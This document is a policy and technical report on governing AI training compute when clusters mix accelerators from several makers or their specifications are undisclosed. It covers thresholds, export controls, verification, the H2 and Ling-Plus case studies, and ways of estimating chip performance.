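# Governing AI compute when training clusters mix chips from several makers and their specifications are not disclosed

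## What mixed clusters are and why regulators count compute

In AI policy, "compute" means the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic of machine learning. These include Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium, and the neural processing units (NPUs) made by Huawei and other Chinese firms. Since 2022 governments have written rules based on how fast such chips are, who gets them and how much arithmetic went into a model.

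Those rules are simplest to apply when a developer trains a model at one site on one type of well-documented chip. They are harder to apply to a mixed cluster, a set of connected machines with accelerators of different designs, usually from different makers. They are harder still when the operator withholds the chips' names or gives their speed and memory only as a range, because officials then lack some of the numbers they need to apply the rules.

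### What an accelerator does and how to rate one

A model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted it, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly, then repeats with the next batch. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers, and an accelerator performs thousands of these operations at once. A large model does not fit on one chip, so many chips share the work and keep exchanging intermediate results. A chip's memory and connection speed therefore matter as well as its arithmetic speed.

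Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and one TFLOPS is 10^12 FLOP/s. A chip's peak rate is the most operations per second it could perform if its arithmetic units never had to wait for data. The peak depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8, and FP4 uses 4, while INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits. Shorter formats usually run faster on the same chip, so a peak rate is ambiguous unless its format is given.

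In practice, chips spend some of their time waiting, so they do less work than their peak rates allow. Utilization is the number of operations that a model's training mathematically requires, divided by the number the chips could have performed at peak rate in the same time. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training one model across several makers' chips, describes a "Chip A" that reaches 182 TFLOPS at FP16 and a "Chip C" that reaches 512. At its peak rate, Chip A could perform at most about 1.6 × 10^19 operations in a day. Suppose that the training it did that day required 6.3 × 10^18. Its utilization was 40%. If Chip C did the same amount of training in a day, its utilization was about 14%. An analyst who had only the peak rates would have credited Chip C with 2.8 times as much work as Chip A, although both did the same amount. If Chip A's peak rate were twice as high in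 FP8, an analyst who mistakenly divided by that rate would report 20% utilization for the same work.

### Why governments settled on compute

A government that wants some control over advanced AI has practical reasons to regulate compute rather than data, algorithms, finished models or the people who build them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reduces these reasons to three properties. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a state can stop a buyer from getting advanced chips. It is quantifiable, because operations can be counted, and the total is a rough proxy for what a model can do.

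*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the fuller version of this argument and compares compute with uranium. A chip is a rivalrous good, meaning that while one developer has it, another cannot, whereas many developers can have the same algorithm or dataset. Chips also come from a supply chain with a handful of bottlenecks, so regulators have few places to watch. The paper acknowledges that once a developer has released a model's parameters, many people can download the model and run it on their own machines, without a large central stock of chips. Control over compute is therefore effective mostly before release.

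The paper's case that anyone can quantify hardware in "relatively objective ways" depends on the hardware's technical features (operations per second, communication bandwidth and memory). These figures are missing for a chip whose specifications are undisclosed. Somebody could still find and count such chips, but the count would no longer show how much compute they provide.

Governments use compute in three ways. One is to set a threshold, an amount of compute above which legal duties begin. A training-compute threshold applies to the total operations used to train a model, such as the 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. A thousand of the Chip As above, at 40% utilization, would need more than four years to reach that figure. A capacity threshold applies to how fast a cluster could compute, whatever its operator does with it. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, had one for large clusters.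 Ansari objects that the EU figure is fixed while the compute used for frontier models has doubled roughly every six months, and that the law depends on someone being able to measure or report training compute reliably.

Export controls apply earlier, at the point of sale. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised the rules a year later. Officials classify a chip mainly by its total processing performance, a score that multiplies its peak rate by the bit length of the number format. The advantage is that they don't need to know anything about a training run. But Ansari points out that the controls depend on someone being able, after the sale, to confirm who ends up using a chip, notice when it travels on through a third country, and stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent chips in the cloud or pooling a larger number of weaker ones.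 The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Pooling weaker chips is also one use of a mixed cluster.

The remaining approach is tracking with verification. Tracking means keeping a record of where chips are and who controls them. Verification means checking an operator's declaration about a cluster or a training run against evidence that the operator cannot easily fake. That evidence might come from cloud billing records, electricity meters or, one day, tamper-resistant counters inside the chips. Ansari sorts twenty such mechanisms by readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari also reports that, as of April 2026, the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and none had an independent technical means of checking them.

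### Three kinds of mixing

Tang and colleagues list several practical reasons why developers mix chips: one maker may not be able to supply enough, some chips suit some tasks better, older chips are still installed when newer ones arrive, and waiting for enough identical machines to become free delays work. Export controls presumably make the shortage worse in China, but none of these reasons is specific to China.

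How a developer mixes chips strongly affects what an official can find out. The hardest arrangement to engineer is a mixed job, in which several chip types work on one model at the same time and exchange results as they go. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's H2 system, for example, trained a 100-billion-parameter model this way on 1,024 chips of four designs.

In a moved run, the developer saves the model's state, stops training, and resumes in another cluster with different chips. Only one type of chip is used at a time, but the run's total compute is split across two sets of records, possibly in two companies or two countries. Developers routinely stop and restart runs. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was using part of Amazon's Project Rainier for training in the evenings and pausing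 those runs by day, when customers needed the chips. Those runs were not mixed, because they used only Trainium2 chips. To resume on another maker's chip, a developer also needs software that works on both.

A mixed fleet is the loosest arrangement. The developer owns or rents several types of chip but runs each job on only one type, so the fleet may contain no mixed clusters.

Anthropic, an American company, has the best-documented mixed fleet. Its October 2025 announcement, *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*, described a strategy that used Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. In April, when it announced a further order of TPUs, Anthropic (2026) repeated that it trains and runs Claude on all three, which it said lets it "match workloads to the chips best suited for them". This describes a mixed fleet, but matching a workload to a chip means choosing one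 type for it, so the statement does not imply that one training job uses Nvidia and Google hardware at once.

The company has since described its chips more ambitiously. Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* quotes a public filing in which Anthropic told investors that it manages its capacity as a "single, fungible pool", now with AMD as a fourth chip family, and that software directs workloads to wherever they are most productive. This still describes a fleet, though one in which work moves more freely. It is also a sales pitch. Patrick Moorhead, a chip-industry analyst quoted by Mint, said that Anthropic's mix was not new but that the company was now presenting it as a core advantage, and that switching platforms remains difficult, particularly for training. The one case with numbers fits his caution. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut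 AMD MI355X onboarding*, reported the company's claim that one of its own AI models had cut the work of adopting an AMD chip from as much as twelve months to about three days. But the three days covered only prompt processing, the stage at which a finished model reads a user's request, for one model, and moving a training run is a larger task. If AI-written software reduces that work in the same way, moving runs will become much easier, and an official could no longer assume that a run finished on the chips where it began.

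Reinforcement learning can be a borderline case. A model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make good attempts more likely. The attempts are called rollouts, and Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, write that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 for them. If the parameters are also adjusted on Trainium, the whole run uses one maker's chips. If they are adjusted on GPUs or TPUs, the run is a loosely mixed job. Two makers' chips work on it at the same time, exchanging finished attempts and updated parameters, but they do not share each step of the arithmetic.

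Anthropic is probably not alone in this. OpenAI has announced plans to use chips of its own design, and it also intends to buy Google's chips, according to an unnamed source in a Bloomberg report carried by Mint.

### Four kinds of missing information

The term "undisclosed hardware" covers four separate gaps: an official may not know which chips a cluster contains, what they can do, how many there are, or what they ran. Developers may disclose some of these facts and not others. Tang and colleagues, for example, withhold the names of their chips but give some of the speeds and the total number. Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the Ling-Plus model, has also withheld chip names.

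Public information about Project Rainier seems fairly detailed but has gaps. Albergotti's report names the chip, Trainium2, and gives a count of one million. An Amazon engineer put the potential total at 1,300 exaflops, or 1.3 × 10^21 operations per second, which is 1,300 TFLOPS per chip. The figure was given without a number format, so it can't be compared directly with Chip A's 182 TFLOPS at FP16. According to the report, most of the chips answered users' requests and "a portion" were used for training in the evenings. Without the size of that portion or the number of hours, the training could have been a small experiment or a very large run.

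Financial disclosures alone don't show how much compute went into training a particular model. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, most of it for research and development, with an estimate of less than a third for serving customers. A training-compute threshold applies to one model, and calculating that model's training operations from a company-wide research budget requires knowing which chips the money paid for and how the company divided their time.

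Each regulatory tool fails under a different combination of these gaps. A regulator can apply a training-compute threshold without knowing which chips were used if it knows the model's size and the amount of training data, which largely determine how many operations the training required. Without that information, the regulator has to calculate the total from the number of chips, their speed, the hours they ran and their utilization, and it cannot do so reliably if any of these is unknown. A capacity threshold always requires the number and speed of the chips, regardless of what they ran.

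An export officer has nearly the opposite problem, because the officer classifies each chip on its own. The size of the shipment and the buyer's past training runs don't determine the classification. The officer needs to know what the chip can do, and ordinarily looks that up by the chip's name. If the name is missing, the officer can test a sample, but without either there is little basis for a classification.

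A registry can begin tracking chips with only names and numbers, because it can follow a chip by its serial number without knowing its speed. Speed is necessary only for converting the list into the total computing power of a country or company. Verification depends most on what the chips ran, but it also needs a count of the chips, because an inspector may confirm every operation on the declared machines and still miss a second training run on undeclared ones.

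Mixing widens some of these gaps, depending on the kind of mixing. In a mixed job, the chip types may run at quite different utilizations, so a single average for the cluster can mislead. When a run moves between operators, each holds only part of the evidence, and Ansari notes that a cloud provider's billing records cover only its own business. In a mixed fleet, the compute for each job is fairly easy to add up, but the total stock of chips is hard to count. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on the company's confidential prospectus, lists planned spending over a decade with six partners: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD. Amazon has announced up to five gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic across several generations of Trainium, but that figure measures electrical power, not the number of chips. A regulator could learn a great deal about Trainium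 from Amazon's complete records, but nothing about the Nvidia-based capacity that Anthropic rents from xAI.

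## Training one model on chips from several makers

Compute is hardest to count when a single training job mixes chips from several makers, because the chips contribute to the same training step at different speeds. Several research groups have shown that such jobs work. Their speed depends mainly on how the developer splits the model across the chips, and the published speeds are easy to misread.

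### How developers divide the work

A model's parameters are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Developers usually combine three ways of spreading the layers over many chips.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of each batch. After every batch, the groups combine the adjustments they calculated so that the copies stay identical. For a large model, this means exchanging billions of numbers, and the faster groups have to wait for the slowest.

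In tensor parallelism, several chips split the arithmetic inside each layer and must exchange partial results before they can continue. Tang and colleagues, who built H2, count two such exchanges per layer when text runs forward through the model. Their 100-billion-parameter test model has 96 layers, so each forward pass requires 192 exchanges. The backward pass, which calculates the adjustments to the model, requires more.

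Both methods work best among chips of one type. Each maker supplies its own software for group exchanges, and Nvidia's library can't exchange data with AMD's. Wang, Chang and colleagues point out in *HetCCL* (2026) that customers buy accelerators in complete servers, so chips from two makers connect only over the network between servers, which is usually much slower than the links inside one.

Pipeline parallelism needs far less communication. The developer splits the model into stages of consecutive layers and assigns each stage to a different set of chips. Each stage passes its output to the next and later receives corrections back. This traffic runs between pairs of chips, and much of it can happen while they are calculating. A developer can therefore fill each stage with one maker's chips and use data and tensor parallelism inside it, so that chips from different makers exchange data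 only at the boundaries between stages.

Tang and colleagues illustrate this with an 18-layer model split across sixteen chips of one type and four of another. Eight chips of the first type run the first 8 layers, the other eight run the next 6, and the four chips of the second type run the last 4.

To keep all the stages busy, the software splits each batch into micro-batches and feeds them in one after another. While the second stage works on the first micro-batch, the first stage starts on the second. Leaving aside the time needed to update the parameters, H2's planning software estimates the time for a batch as

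time ≈ b × t(slowest) + the sum of t for the other stages

where b is the number of micro-batches and t is the time that a stage needs for one of them. Suppose that three stages take 2, 2 and 3 seconds and the batch has 10 micro-batches. The batch takes 34 seconds. If the developer moves some layers so that each stage takes 2.33 seconds, it takes 28. The sum at the end of the formula is idle time, when later stages are waiting for their first micro-batch or earlier ones have run out of work. It doesn't grow with b, so larger batches waste a smaller share of the time.

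Giving faster chips more layers can balance the stages, but a fast chip may not have enough memory to hold them. *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) gives an example with a 32-layer model and chips from two unnamed makers. Vendor X's chip had a peak rate of about 300 TFLOPS and 32 GB of memory, and Vendor Y's about 256 TFLOPS and 64 GB. (The same paper gives these figures for Biren's BR104P and Huawei's Ascend 910B.) Dividing the layers by computing speed put 21 on X and 11 on Y, and X ran out of memory. Dividing them by memory put 8 on X and 24 on Y, and the job ran at 55 TFLOPS, although X alone had reached 70 on its share of the layers and Y alone 86. X finished its layers in about 41% of the time Y needed, then waited for Y.

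Developers have two ways to ease the memory problem. One is to put the chips with the most memory in the earliest stages. Each stage keeps its intermediate results for a micro-batch until the corrections come back, and the first stage waits longest. The other is activation recomputation, in which a chip discards intermediate results and recalculates them when it needs them. This saves memory but adds arithmetic. Both H2 and MemX can switch it on for chips that are short of memory and leave it off for the rest.

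There are too many ways to arrange a model across the chips to test them all. Meng and colleagues estimate about 10^8 for a 32-layer model on only 16 chips. But software can pick a good arrangement quickly. H2's planner measures each type of chip on single layers and estimates the rest, and it took about 12 seconds to plan a job for 1,408 chips.

### Moving data between makers' chips

At a boundary between stages, one maker's chip has to send its output to another's. The simple way is to route the data through the host processors, the CPUs that run each server. The sending server copies the data from the chip into its main memory and transmits it, and the receiving server copies it into the other chip. Almost any pair of chips can communicate this way, but the copying is slow.

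The alternative is a direct transfer, in which a network card reads from one chip's memory and the card at the other end writes into the other chip's. The host processor still sets up the connection and gives the instructions, but the data never passes through its memory. The chips' makers don't have to agree on much for this to work, because servers from different makers generally use the same kind of network.

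In communication tests by Wang and colleagues, direct transfers had 17 to 19 times the bandwidth of Gloo, a common library that sends data through the host. Training throughput rose by only about 10% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 20% for an 8-billion-parameter model, because the chips spent most of their time calculating. Similarly, when Tang and colleagues switched a 1,408-chip job from direct transfers to the host route, each batch took only 10.1% longer.

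The two groups disagree about whether direct transfers matter more at larger scale. Wang and colleagues expect them to, since communication takes up a growing share of the time in bigger clusters. Tang and colleagues argue that a bigger model also brings more calculation, which hides the delays. Tang and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they measured a large job, while Wang and colleagues extrapolated from a few servers. On either group's figures, a developer without direct transfers loses perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its training speed. If a government managed to restrict the software for direct transfers, it would slow mixed-chip jobs but not prevent them.

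Wang and colleagues also extended group exchanges across makers. Each maker's chips first add up their results using that maker's library, and the groups then swap subtotals. This makes data parallelism across makers possible, but the combined exchange reached at most about 71% of the slower maker's normal bandwidth. H2 avoids this loss by keeping such exchanges within one type of chip.

### H2's speeds and what they are compared with

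Tang and colleagues first trained their 100-billion-parameter model separately on 256 chips of each type. Each batch contained 2 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes.

| Chip | Peak rate at FP16, as a multiple of the Nvidia A100's | Memory | Workaround when used alone | Tokens per chip per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1 | 96 GB | none | 136.9 |
| B | 0.5 to 1 | 64 GB | activation recomputation | 143.7 |
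| C | below 0.5 | 32 GB | activation recomputation | 46.2 |
| D | 1.5 to 2 | 32 GB | moving data to the host's memory | 99.5 |

The paper's chip labels aren't quite consistent. An earlier passage gives Chip C a peak of 512 TFLOPS, but compared with the A100's peak of 312 TFLOPS, that figure fits only the range for Chip D. The researchers probably mixed up the two letters. Chip D has by far the highest peak rate but still came third, which Tang and colleagues attribute to its small memory and slow communication.

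They then combined the first three types in a job of 768 chips, and all four in a job of 1,024. To score each job, they divided its throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, by the combined throughput of the same chips in separate single-type jobs. A score of 100% would mean that mixing did not reduce throughput.

When the batch was as large as the separate jobs' batches combined, the three-type job scored 109.03% and the four-type job 104.29%. When the batch stayed at 2 million tokens, the scores fell to 89.56% and 77.45%. Idle time in the pipeline probably caused much of the fall, since 1,024 chips were sharing a batch that had previously kept 256 busy. A cluster of 1,024 identical chips would also lose speed with so small a batch, so 77.45% overstates the loss from mixing itself. But developers can't choose the larger batch for speed alone, because batch size affects how well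 a model learns.

The constant-batch results also suggest that adding chips to a mixed job can be a poor use of them. By the paper's figures, the 768-chip job processed about 74,900 tokens per second and the 1,024-chip job about 84,500. The 256 Chip Ds added about 9,600 tokens per second, compared with about 25,500 in a job of their own.

Tang and colleagues call the scores above 100% "superlinear". The chips did better together because the mixed job removed work that they had been doing only to get round their own limits. Alone, Chip B had to repeat calculations to fit the model into its memory. In a mixed job, Chip A can take the early stages, which need the most memory, and Chip B can take later ones without repeating calculations. Chip D's baseline was slow for a related reason, as it had to keep moving data to and from the host.

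Those baselines are fair for a laboratory that already owns all four types and is deciding whether to run one job or four. Comparing against them doesn't show that a mixed cluster would outperform the same amount of hardware from a single maker whose chips had enough memory. The paper's abstract also reports a maximum gain of 16.37%, but the text doesn't identify the experiment that produced it.

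The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time from a job with 384 Chip As and 1,024 Chip Bs. Replacing H2's uneven pipeline with an ordinary uniform one made each batch take 26.4% longer, a much larger slowdown than the 10.1% from sending data through the host. Removing H2's method for passing data between stages that split their layers differently slowed the job by 4.8%, and removing the fine-grained overlap of transfers with calculation slowed it by 1.8%. So most of the benefit came from planning, which needs no special hardware.

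The largest configuration had 2,432 chips, 384 of type A and 2,048 of type B. All of these were throughput tests, and the paper doesn't report a finished 100-billion-parameter model. At the speeds in the table, the largest configuration would process about 30 billion tokens a day, so it would need around 300 days to process the 9 trillion tokens that Ant Group used for its Ling-Plus model. Hardware would fail during a run that long, and small numerical differences between the chips would have time to accumulate.

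### Ling-Plus: a finished model, probably a moved run

Ling-Plus has 290 billion parameters, of which it uses 28.8 billion for any one token. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report by Ant Group's Ling Team, says that the company trained it on 9 trillion tokens "across five distinct hardware configurations". The report calls the chips Devices A to E and gives their peak rates, memory and hourly costs. (These letters have nothing to do with H2's.)

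Ant estimated that training on one trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan with Device D, the fastest of the five, and 5.08 million with lower-specification hardware, a saving of 20%. The report doesn't specify which hardware the lower figure refers to. According to its price list, Device A cost about a third less than Device D per unit of peak rate, while Devices B, C and E all cost more. Unless those three ran unusually efficiently, most of the saving must have come from Device A. In that case, Ant would have made the saving by using Device A alone, provided that it could get enough of them.

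The report does not say explicitly how the five configurations shared the work, but most of its language describes moving a training run from one platform to another. It discusses "transitioning training tasks across different accelerators", copying saved versions of the model between clusters, and finding after a migration that training progressed differently on the new platform. The engineers had to align the calculations on the two platforms before they got the results they expected.

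One passage in the report is consistent with a mixed job. Ant adopted a training method called EDiT, in which groups of chips train their own copies of the model for a while before combining them. The groups can synchronise after a set time instead of a set number of steps, so a faster group completes more steps before each exchange. The report recommends this for clusters with "diverse hardware capabilities". In principle, chips from different makers could use this method for data parallelism without constant communication. But the report doesn't say that Ant used it across makers for Ling-Plus, and it is still more likely that the run was moved from one maker's chips to another's.

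### Results from 2026

*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training job on a mix of publicly named chips reached up to 98% of the throughput of an all-Nvidia system. The researchers, who work for the company Zettabyte AI, ran a small test. They connected one server with eight Nvidia H200s to one with eight AMD MI325Xs and trained two models, of 8 and 7 billion parameters, for 500 steps. The AMD chips handled fewer layers than the Nvidia chips, 15 versus 17 for the larger model and 12 versus 16 for the smaller.

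The figures make sense only as averages per chip, because the mixed system had lower figures than the all-Nvidia system despite having twice as many chips. The all-Nvidia system was a single server with eight chips. Per chip, the mixed job reached 98.2% of the Nvidia rate on the larger model and 94.4% on the smaller, and in both cases it was slightly faster than the AMD server alone. On H2's scale, which compares a mixed job's speed with the combined speed of its parts run separately, the results are roughly 99.5% and 98%.

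That is a very small loss, but the conditions were favourable. The two chips ran at nearly the same speed, and the models were small enough that neither chip needed the workarounds that burdened H2's baselines. Training still hung often during development, and the team had to debug it extensively before it ran reliably. Hu and colleagues also warn that dividing the layers badly can make the mixed job slower than the slowest single-maker server.

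Adding servers helped less in one of Wang and colleagues' tests, which combined Nvidia's A800 with another maker's chip. Four mixed servers trained an 8-billion-parameter model 56% faster than two Nvidia servers, and eight mixed servers were up to 51% faster than four. Eight mixed servers were therefore at most about 2.4 times as fast as two Nvidia servers. Meng and colleagues used 20 chips from three makers and simulated clusters of 40 and 60.

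The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) has made the broadest effort to turn such experiments into ordinary software. It develops FlagOS, an open-source collection of tools whose communication library works with eleven chipmakers' own libraries. In March, GMT8 Press' *Moore's Thread* (2026), a news item about one of the participating chipmakers, reported that BAAI had tested training three models on six types of AI chip, both separately and in mixtures. The item doesn't give the number of chips or the speeds. In April 2024, the release notes for FlagScale, the part of FlagOS that manages training, listed a version of the 70-billion-parameter Aquila2 model trained on Nvidia and Iluvatar chips together, also without the number of chips. If that description is accurate, training fairly large models on mixed chips dates back at least two years.

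### How common mixing is likely to be

Chip shortages are the strongest reason to expect more training on mixed chips. Ant lists its five devices in order of availability, and the fastest is fourth. Ant also says that AI services need its best chips at busy times, which leaves fewer for training. If a developer has a thousand old chips of one type and a thousand new ones of another, and neither group is enough to train the model it wants, it has a good reason to try using both together, even if the job loses a fifth of its speed.

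A developer that can get enough of one chip has little reason to train a model on chips from two makers. It would have to make the makers' software work together, plan around the weaknesses of both chips, and work out which side is at fault when training fails. The large American developers seem instead to use different chips for different jobs. Anthropic, as described above, matches workloads to chips. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta trains its recommendation models on AMD's MI350X at production scale, after narrowing a communication gap with Nvidia from a factor of two to 10–15%. That work makes it easier for Meta to choose either maker for a job, but it isn't evidence that Meta runs one job on both.

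In China, Huawei offers a way to make up for weaker chips without mixing makers. Its SuperPoDs link large numbers of its Ascend chips through high-speed connections, so that they work more like a single machine. In September 2025 Huawei announced one with 8,192 chips for the end of 2026 and another with 15,488 for the end of 2027. A customer who adds another maker's chips has to connect them from outside over a slower network, which loses much of the benefit of the SuperPoD's fast connections. Whether these systems reduce mixing depends on how many Huawei can make. If production falls short, Chinese developers will still have to combine whatever chips they can buy.

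Even an all-Huawei cluster may contain several types of chip. *ETH* (2026), which describes a training system of that name, reports tests on a cluster with three versions of the Ascend 910B that differ in speed, memory and communication. Mixing these versions is easier than mixing chips from different makers because the versions share their software, but anyone calculating the cluster's total capacity would still have to rate each version separately.

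None of the work described here documents a frontier-scale training job across makers. H2 comes closest in the number of chips, but it was a speed test. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence about what companies do in private. A Chinese developer that had pooled restricted chips with domestic ones would have good reason to keep quiet about it, and the published descriptions of both H2 and Ling-Plus leave out the chips' names. But mixed jobs at the scale of a thousand chips are clearly possible, and the loss of speed is small enough that a developer short of hardware might accept it.

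For now, training runs that are moved from one type of chip to another probably deserve more of a regulator's attention. Ant appears to have finished training a 290-billion-parameter model this way by early 2025, and its report doesn't specify how many of the 9 trillion tokens each type of chip processed.

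## Finding out what an undisclosed chip can do

To work out the compute behind a training run like Ling-Plus from its hardware, an official needs each chip's peak rate in every number format, memory size and speed, link speed to other chips, and power draw. Nvidia and AMD publish most of these figures, but other makers may not. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering computing power, notes that Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for its Ascend 910B. In such cases, an official has to rely on the maker's announcements, figures in other people's papers, the chip's physical structure or, best of all, measurements on a sample.

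### Roadmaps and product pages

A maker's roadmap, its plan for chips it has yet to sell, helps with forecasts, but the plan can change a good deal before anyone receives a chip. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* covered Huawei's first roadmap and listed the planned Ascend 970 at 4 PFLOPS (4,000 TFLOPS) in FP8 and 8 PFLOPS in FP4. A year later, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* gave 3.6 PFLOPS in FP8, a tenth lower, and 14 PFLOPS in FP4, three-quarters higher.

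A product page is better evidence because it describes something on sale, though it is still the seller's own claim. For its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, Huawei lists the total performance of a cabinet with 64 Ascend 950DT chips. Dividing by 64 gives lower figures than the roadmap's:

| Ascend 950DT | Roadmap | Product page, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 peak | 2 PFLOPS | 1.78 PFLOPS |
| FP8 peak | 1 PFLOPS | 0.92 PFLOPS |
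| FP16 peak | not listed | 0.49 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 144 GB | 96 GB |
| Link bandwidth | 2 TB/s | 1.68 TB/s |

The related 950PR also went on sale with lower specifications than the roadmap listed. The roadmap gave it 2 PFLOPS in FP4 and 128 GB of memory, while the card that Huawei sells has 1.56 PFLOPS and 112 GB, according to Tom's Hardware. Makers often sell several versions of one design, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Huawei misled anyone. But an analyst who used the roadmap to rate a cluster of these cards would overstate its peak FP4 performance by 28%.

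### Figures in research papers

Engineers who write software for a chip usually state its peak rate when they describe their test machines. Their figures for the 910B in FP16 differ, and the highest is about 56% above the lowest. *AscSpMM* (2026) gives 313 TFLOPS for a version called the 910B3. *AscendFHE* (2026) gives 295 for the same version, a figure derived from Huawei's software. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) gives 376 for a 910B with 24 cores, the blocks that contain the arithmetic units. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* uses a third-party estimate of about 400, and Meng and colleagues used 256 in their MemX experiments.

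Some of this spread is probably real, because the 910B comes in several versions. The 376 figure equals 15.7 TFLOPS per core, and 20 of those cores would give 313, so two of the papers may describe the same design with different numbers of cores switched on. The 256 figure looks more like a mix-up, because *SGEMM-cube* (2025) gives that rate for the original Ascend 910, an older chip. Neither explains why the same version is listed at both 295 and 313.

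Even a well-documented chip's name can be too vague to establish its performance. Nvidia's H100 has an FP16 peak of 756 TFLOPS as a plug-in card and 989 TFLOPS as a module for larger servers. The Chinese maker Hygon has a K100 with 24.5 TFLOPS and a K100-AI with 192 TFLOPS.

Tang and colleagues give speed ranges for H2's unnamed chips that work out at 156–312 TFLOPS for Chips A and B, below 156 for Chip C, and 468–624 for Chip D. Chip A's exact figure, 182, falls within its range. The paper's text assigns 512 TFLOPS to Chip C, but that figure probably belongs to Chip D, whose range it fits. The stated memory can't confirm this because both chips have 32 GB.

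The label greatly affects estimates of the capacity of the 1,024-chip cluster, which had 256 chips of each type. If the 512 TFLOPS belongs to Chip D, the cluster's peak was between 218,000 and 297,000 TFLOPS. If the text were right about Chip C, the peak would be between 337,000 and 417,000 TFLOPS.

The ranges don't identify the products the laboratory used, either. Chip B has 64 GB of memory and between half and all of the A100's speed. A 64 GB 910B fits that description at 295 TFLOPS but is slightly too fast at 313. Hygon's K100-AI, which also has 64 GB, fits too.

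### Sparse and dense peak rates

Press comparisons can be wrong by a factor of two because some peak rates assume sparse data. On recent Nvidia chips, data is sparse when two of every four numbers in one of the two grids being multiplied are zeros. The chip skips the multiplications by zero, but the advertised rate counts them. Developers generally train large models on dense data, without this pattern of zeros, so the dense rate is the right one for counting training compute.

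In its September 2026 comparison, Tom's Hardware listed FP8 performance as 4 PFLOPS for Nvidia's H200, 1 for Huawei's 950DT and 2 for the planned 960DT. The H200 datasheet (NVIDIA, 2023) gives 3,958 TFLOPS, footnoted "With sparsity". The dense rate is half that, 1,979 TFLOPS. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, uses dense rates when it compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. On that basis, the H200 is about twice as fast as the 950DT, rather than four times, and the 960DT would roughly match the H200. This assumes that Huawei's figures are dense, which its product page doesn't specify.

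The same press table lists two FP4 rates for the Nvidia B300, 15 PFLOPS sparse and 20 PFLOPS dense. The labels must have been swapped, since skipping zeros can't lower the peak rate.

An analyst can't tell from a figure alone whether it is a dense or a sparse rate. For the H200, 1,979 TFLOPS is both the dense rate in FP8 and the sparse rate in FP16. The analyst has to find the footnote or a source that gives both rates. The choice of rate can decide which side of a legal limit a chip falls on. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800 if calculated from the dense FP8 rate and 31,700 from the sparse one, and a US licensing rule described below has a limit of 21,000.

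### What a teardown reveals

Taking a chip apart gives evidence that doesn't depend on the maker's claims. A laboratory opens the package and photographs the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. It can then measure the die, count its cores and identify the memory. It can also cut thin slices of the die and examine them under an electron microscope, which lets it measure individual transistors and often work out which factory process produced them.

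*Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, from Tom's Hardware, reported on die photographs of two Ascend chips. The original 910 has 32 cores on 456 mm² of silicon, while the 910B appears to have 25 on 666 mm². One of the papers above lists 24 cores for the 910B, so the twenty-fifth may be a spare that lets Huawei sell a die with one defective core. The article says the Chinese manufacturer SMIC is commonly believed to make the 910B's die, but doesn't present this as a finding from the photographs.

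Teardowns can also correct beliefs about where a chip came from. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the Canadian firm TechInsights examined several samples of Huawei's newer 910C and found dies made by Taiwan's TSMC and parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. These findings matter for estimating how many more chips Huawei can make, but they are little help in judging the chips' speed.

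A photograph can cast doubt on a product description. Huawei presents the 950PR's memory as its own version of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that sits right beside the die. Epoch AI examined a purported image of the chip and judged that the memory was too far from the die for that, and more likely a slower type. This judgment depends on the image, which may not be genuine.

The main thing a teardown can't establish is a chip's speed. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's N+3 process. They found that its circuits were about as dense as those of TSMC's N6 process, but without comparable performance or efficiency. Two kinds of core also failed to hold their rated maximum clock speeds. They measured the smallest dimensions from a handful of cuts, and they advise treating the absolute values as approximate.

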